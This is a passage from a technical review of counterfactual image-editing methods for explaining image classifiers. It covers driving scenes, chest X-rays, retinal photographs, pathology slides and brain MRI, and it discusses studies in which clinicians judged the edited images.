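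The other seven people in the counterfactual group didn't mention the left side. Zemni and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust automated tests for bias, in which a second network checks whether the edits change the biased attribute. An edit may contain evidence of bias that the viewer doesn't notice.

Participants also had to distinguish the edits from errors in OCTET's reconstructions. Reconstructed images had an average LPIPS distance of about 0.42 from the originals, and Zemni and colleagues report that the counterfactual search did not increase this distance. In 8.7% of cases, reconstruction alone changed the classifier's output. Thirteen people mentioned the left side despite these errors, which suggests that a car's position is an easy change to see and name.

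The OCTET and Two4Two studies differed in their tasks, pictures and comparisons, which may explain why OCTET showed a clear advantage while the difference in the Two4Two study was small and non-significant. In the Two4Two study, Sixt and colleagues gave every group 50 pictures. In the OCTET study, both groups saw the same 16 scenes with the classifier's answers, but one group also saw 16 counterfactuals, each a further scene with the opposite answer. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing twice as many examples. Researchers could check this by giving the control group 32 real street scenes, half with each answer.

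## Medical images and what clinicians saw in the edits

People described StylEx's edits to faces in everyday words, such as "glasses". But in a medical image, the feature that matters may be a faint shadow a few pixels wide, a sign that only specialists can name, or one that nobody has named yet. Some researchers have therefore shown edited images to radiologists, eye doctors and pathologists. Others still publish methods without this step. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), for example, leaves tests with clinicians to future work.

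### Latent Shift on chest X-rays

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, wanted a method that would work with any existing chest X-ray classifier that supplies gradients. They trained an autoencoder, with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, on four public collections of X-rays, separately from the classifier $f$. To explain a prediction, they encode the X-ray as $z=E(x)$, compute a single gradient and move the code along it:

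$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda).$$

A positive $\lambda$ exaggerates the features behind the prediction, and a negative one removes them. The xGEM search computes a new gradient after every step, but Latent Shift keeps the first one, so all its codes lie on a straight line. The decoded pictures are the frames of a short looping video. A simple search sets the range of $\lambda$ so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. Cohen and colleagues made the fall larger than the rise because diseases were easiest to see when the video removed them.

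With a large code, edits for an enlarged heart produced scattered spots around the heart. A smaller code made the heart itself grow and shrink, but if the code was too small, the ribs disappeared. The researchers settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. A 2025 paper, *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*, extends the method to CT scans and saves memory by sending gradients through only some of the slices at a time.

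### Did the videos help radiologists catch errors?

Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, 240 X-rays in which a classifier had predicted one of six findings. Half the predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each case twice, once with three heat maps made by older methods and once with the Latent Shift video and its own heat map. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

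*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, adds results for single findings. The table gives the change in average confidence when the radiologists saw the video instead of the older heat maps:

| Predicted finding | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All six findings | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

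The rise in confidence was statistically significant for correct predictions ($p=0.01$) but not for wrong ones ($p=0.57$). However, the two changes differ by only 0.11 points, or about 1.2 standard errors if all the ratings are treated as independent, which could easily be chance. The study therefore shows that the videos made radiologists slightly more confident when the classifier was right, but not that they became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility of overconfidence and add that some of the labels may have been wrong.

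Single cases were more informative. The classifier sometimes mistook a port (a device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs) for a mass. In the video, the port shrank, which made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also concluded that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) only because the image showed a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition. The heat maps were consistent with this, since they barely overlapped with the areas experts had outlined as pneumothorax. The classifier's input was only 224 by 224 pixels, which may also have hidden fine detail at the edge of the lung.

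The videos lacked some of the evidence for a finding, because every frame comes from the decoder and a sign lost in reconstruction is absent from the whole video. Reconstruction alone lowered the classifier's output by an average of 0.12 for X-rays with the finding and 0.04 for those without it. For masses, one classifier's average output fell from 0.61 to 0.49, just below the study's 0.5 threshold for a positive prediction. One radiologist noted cases in which the classifier correctly predicted a mass but the explanation missed some large masses. The classifier's output may not have depended on them, or the autoencoder may have been unable to change them.

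### An expert panel looks at StylEx

Whereas Cohen and colleagues asked radiologists about predictions one at a time, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, asked experts what a classifier had learned overall. They used StylEx, which trains a generator to preserve the output of an already trained classifier, on eight tasks involving chest X-rays or photographs of the outer eye or retina. Doctors can do some of these tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but are not trained to do others, such as telling from a retinal photograph whether a patient smokes.

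Each generator had 5,952 coordinates. Lang and colleagues dropped the 2,048 in the first two layers, which tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, and kept those that moved the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction on enough images. This left 42 coordinates across the eight tasks. Because time was short, an expert in each field picked a subset for the panel, based on whether each change was clear, realistic and different from the others. The panel saw 15 coordinates in total.

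The X-ray panel had a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers and four other specialists, including epidemiologists. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. The clinicians described the change they saw in five animated examples, and the social scientists then added their interpretations. Finally, everyone reviewed the notes alone and met to discuss them.

The panel's readings fall roughly into three groups:

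| Reading | Change in the image, and the answer it favoured |
|---|---|
| Known sign (7) | Spokes in the lens, or a dimmer red reflection from the eye: cataract. Fainter vessels on the white of the eye: low haemoglobin. Wider retinal veins: smoker. Narrower retinal arteries: high blood pressure. Larger left side of the heart, or wider centre of the chest: abnormal X-ray |
| Probable effect of how the data arose (5) | Thicker eyeliner: low haemoglobin. Thinner pale ring around the cornea: high blood sugar. Darker picture: abnormal X-ray. Lower collarbones, or smaller upper lungs: Black patient |
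| Open question (3) | Paler eyelid margin: high blood sugar. More visible vessels behind the retina: male. More conspicuous bones: Black patient |

Some known signs are better evidence than others. Spokes in the lens help define a cataract case, so finding them mainly confirms that the method works. Participants reported their own smoking status, so the classifier must have learned about the wider veins from the images, without anyone labelling them.

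Lang and colleagues could partly test the eyeliner reading. They had trained the same classifier to predict sex as well, and thicker eyeliner also raised its output for "female". Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so make-up probably served as a clue to sex. For the darker X-rays, the panel suspected portable machines, which staff use at the bedside of sicker patients and which give more variable exposure. (The paper's abstract calls these images underexposed, but its results and tables describe over-exposure, which does darken an X-ray.)

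Experts can easily explain a change in the wrong direction, as they did with the ring around the cornea. Before they knew which way the effect ran, the medical experts reasoned that a thicker ring is associated with older age, and older age with worse control of blood sugar. The classifier had learned to associate a thicker ring with better control. The panel then proposed that patients with severe diabetic eye disease had left the screening programme, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

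Something similar happened with the collarbones, which sit higher in portable X-rays. Portable views made up 68.9% of Black patients' images in this collection and 75.9% of White patients', although the panel had expected Black patients to have more of them because they are admitted to hospital more often. This difference would explain the direction of the effect, but Lang and colleagues still call for further investigation.

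The seven known signs out of 15 do not give a success rate for StylEx, because choosing plausible-looking changes favours signs that doctors already know, and an implausible-looking change could be either a fault of the generator or a discovery. Lang and colleagues also report coordinates that the experts could not describe or explain. Four of the eight classifiers fell short of the researchers' target accuracy. The one for high blood sugar ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it only 70% of the time, so the hypothesis about pale eyelid margins is based on a fairly weak classifier.

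### Diffusion autoencoders on tumour tissue

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, used a diffusion autoencoder to edit images of stained tissue on microscope slides, and checked the edits in more ways than either of the earlier studies. Their main example was microsatellite instability in bowel cancer. This instability is a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A pathologist can't see the errors on a slide, but tumours that have them tend to look different.

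Their method, MoPaDi, has four steps:

1. Cut each slide into square tiles, and encode each tile as a semantic code of 512 numbers and a noise code.
2. Train a classifier to predict the patient's status from the semantic codes of many tiles together, since the labels belong to patients and not to single tiles.
3. Pick the five tiles that contributed most to the prediction. For each one, compute the gradient $d$ of the target class's score with respect to the tile's normalised code $z$.
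4. Decode $z+512\,\alpha\,d$ with the original noise code, for several values of $\alpha$.

Three pathologists looked at 52 series of tiles, each running from the original to the final edit, and ticked features on a prepared list. In edits towards instability, glands disappeared and solid growth and mucus increased, changes that pathologists already associate with the condition. Edits in the other direction showed the reverse. The reported percentages are generous because a feature was counted as present if any one pathologist ticked it. A prepared list is also poorly suited to finding signs that nobody has named.

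A separate program counted cell types in the same kind of edits, so the counts don't depend on what a pathologist expects to see. It found more immune cells in edits towards instability and fewer in edits away from it, which again fits what is known about these tumours.

Žigutytė and colleagues also tested realism by showing four raters 150 real and 150 generated tiles. The raters judged 41.7% of the generated tiles to be real. Raters who guessed each answer equally often would call 50% of them real, but these raters tended to call doubtful tiles real, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the real tiles they called real.

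### Tissue or dye?

Hospitals stain their slides slightly differently, and many of the edits changed colour as well as structure. To find out which change mattered, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each original $x$ and its counterfactual $x'$. One, $x_s$, had the original's structure with the counterfactual's stain, and the other, $x_m$, had the counterfactual's structure with the original's stain. With $s$ for the classifier's score, the stain's share of the change is

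$$\varphi_{\text{stain}}=\tfrac12\big[s(x_s)-s(x)\big]+\tfrac12\big[s(x')-s(x_m)\big],$$

which averages the effect of changing the stain before and after the structure. The share for structure has the same form, and the two add up to the whole change.

For edits towards instability in 108 patients, the median score rose by 8.9. Structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and stain for 1.1. The researchers point out that their program separates stain from structure only approximately, but the test is still useful because it tries each change separately on the classifier.

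The classifier that these edits explain is mediocre, however. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged 0.73 and fell to 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treat this example mainly as an audit of the classifier.

In their results for other cancers, some edits changed the label without convincingly changing the disease. For two types of lung cancer, 98.8% of the edits got the opposite label at one setting, but some edited tiles kept features of the original type that are unusual in the target type. In breast cancer, about 97% of the edits got the opposite label at the strongest setting, but when the target was ductal cancer, the mixture of cells remained different from that in real ductal tumours.

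### Asking doctors for a diagnosis

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal photographs edited with a diffusion model, five ophthalmologists diagnosed 40 images rather than filling in a checklist, which can steer a viewer towards the expected answer. Half the images were real and half were counterfactuals, and each half contained ten healthy eyes and ten with diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral. The doctors graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly ($p=0.6$).

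This is good evidence that the edits contained signs doctors could use, but not that those signs were as clear as those in real images. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.41 to 1.65, so the odds of a correct answer could have been less than half as high for the edits as for real images, or considerably higher. The method also tends to produce small or moderate lesions, so the test provides little evidence about severe disease.

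### Would the disease look like this in this patient?

An ophthalmologist can confirm that an edited image shows diabetic damage to the retina, but not that this patient's retina would have looked that way with diabetes. The generator's training images come from different people, most of whom were pictured only with the disease or only without it.

A generator may draw much the same disease in every patient. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes a face model that gave similar results for many different originals. The usual scores did not detect this, because the results had the requested attribute and were about as far from their originals as edits tailored to each face would be. A radiologist who sees only one edited X-ray might miss the same fault, so viewing many patients' edits side by side would help.

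For slow diseases, researchers can compare a prediction with a later scan. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) sets up this test with 30 people who had repeated brain MRI scans. The method inverts each person's first scan, generates new scans with details such as age changed, and measures the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that grow with age. Even if the ventricles are accurate, the rest of the brain may not be. A benchmark, *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025), found that current models could change a chosen region but failed to preserve the others.

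Measuring how far an image's latent code moves can't replace following patients over time. *Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation* (2025) measures how long a simulated process must run before a classifier gives a knee X-ray a different arthritis grade, and interprets the pattern as matching clinical progression. But it also describes the classifier's boundary as a steep cliff, where a tiny step can raise the probability from below 0.5 to above 0.8. The measured time therefore depends heavily on where that boundary lies, and only later X-rays of the same knees could show whether the time tracks the disease.

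This matters a great deal if a doctor or patient mistakes an edit for a forecast. It matters little to a developer who wants to know what a classifier responds to, because an edit can reveal that the classifier responds to a port or a chest tube even if the edit doesn't predict what will happen to the patient.

### How a generator erases or invents a lesion

When a code leaves a detail uncertain, a generator tends to fill it in with whatever was common in training. Suppose one training scan in 1,000 has a nodule, and a certain code is 20 times as likely to come from a scan with a nodule as from one without. The chance of a nodule is still only $20/(20+999)$, or about 2%, so a generator that draws likely pictures will nearly always leave it out. If half the training scans had nodules, the same generator could add nodules that the original scan lacked. It would draw one a third of the time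 even for a code twice as likely to come from a scan without a nodule.

In the first StylEx paper, a generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas, an extreme case of erasure. Training on diseased scans doesn't fully solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues' autoencoder was trained on thousands of X-rays with disease, but its reconstructions still lost some of the information the classifier used.

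The word "healthy" can also mislead. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) trains a model to replace damaged brain tissue with healthy tissue. Its training scans count as "approximately healthy" if they show no large lesions, such as tumours or strokes, so they include some from older people with shrunken brains or small areas of damage in the white matter. A model trained this way may leave such damage in place, or add it where there was none.

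Radiologists' realism ratings measure how natural the replaced tissue looks, not whether it is right. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. The radiologist often gave both kinds middling scores for realism, and noted low contrast and cropped tissue in the original data set. A low score may therefore reflect a poor original image.

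An edit is easier to check when someone has chosen the disease in advance. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a specified finding to a chest X-ray so that researchers can test whether a classifier responds to it. In its reader studies, 93% of the images appeared realistic and 89% to 99% correctly showed the requested finding. If an image doesn't correctly show the finding, a classifier that doesn't report it may be right, so a radiologist has to confirm that the finding is there before anyone counts the answer as a mistake.
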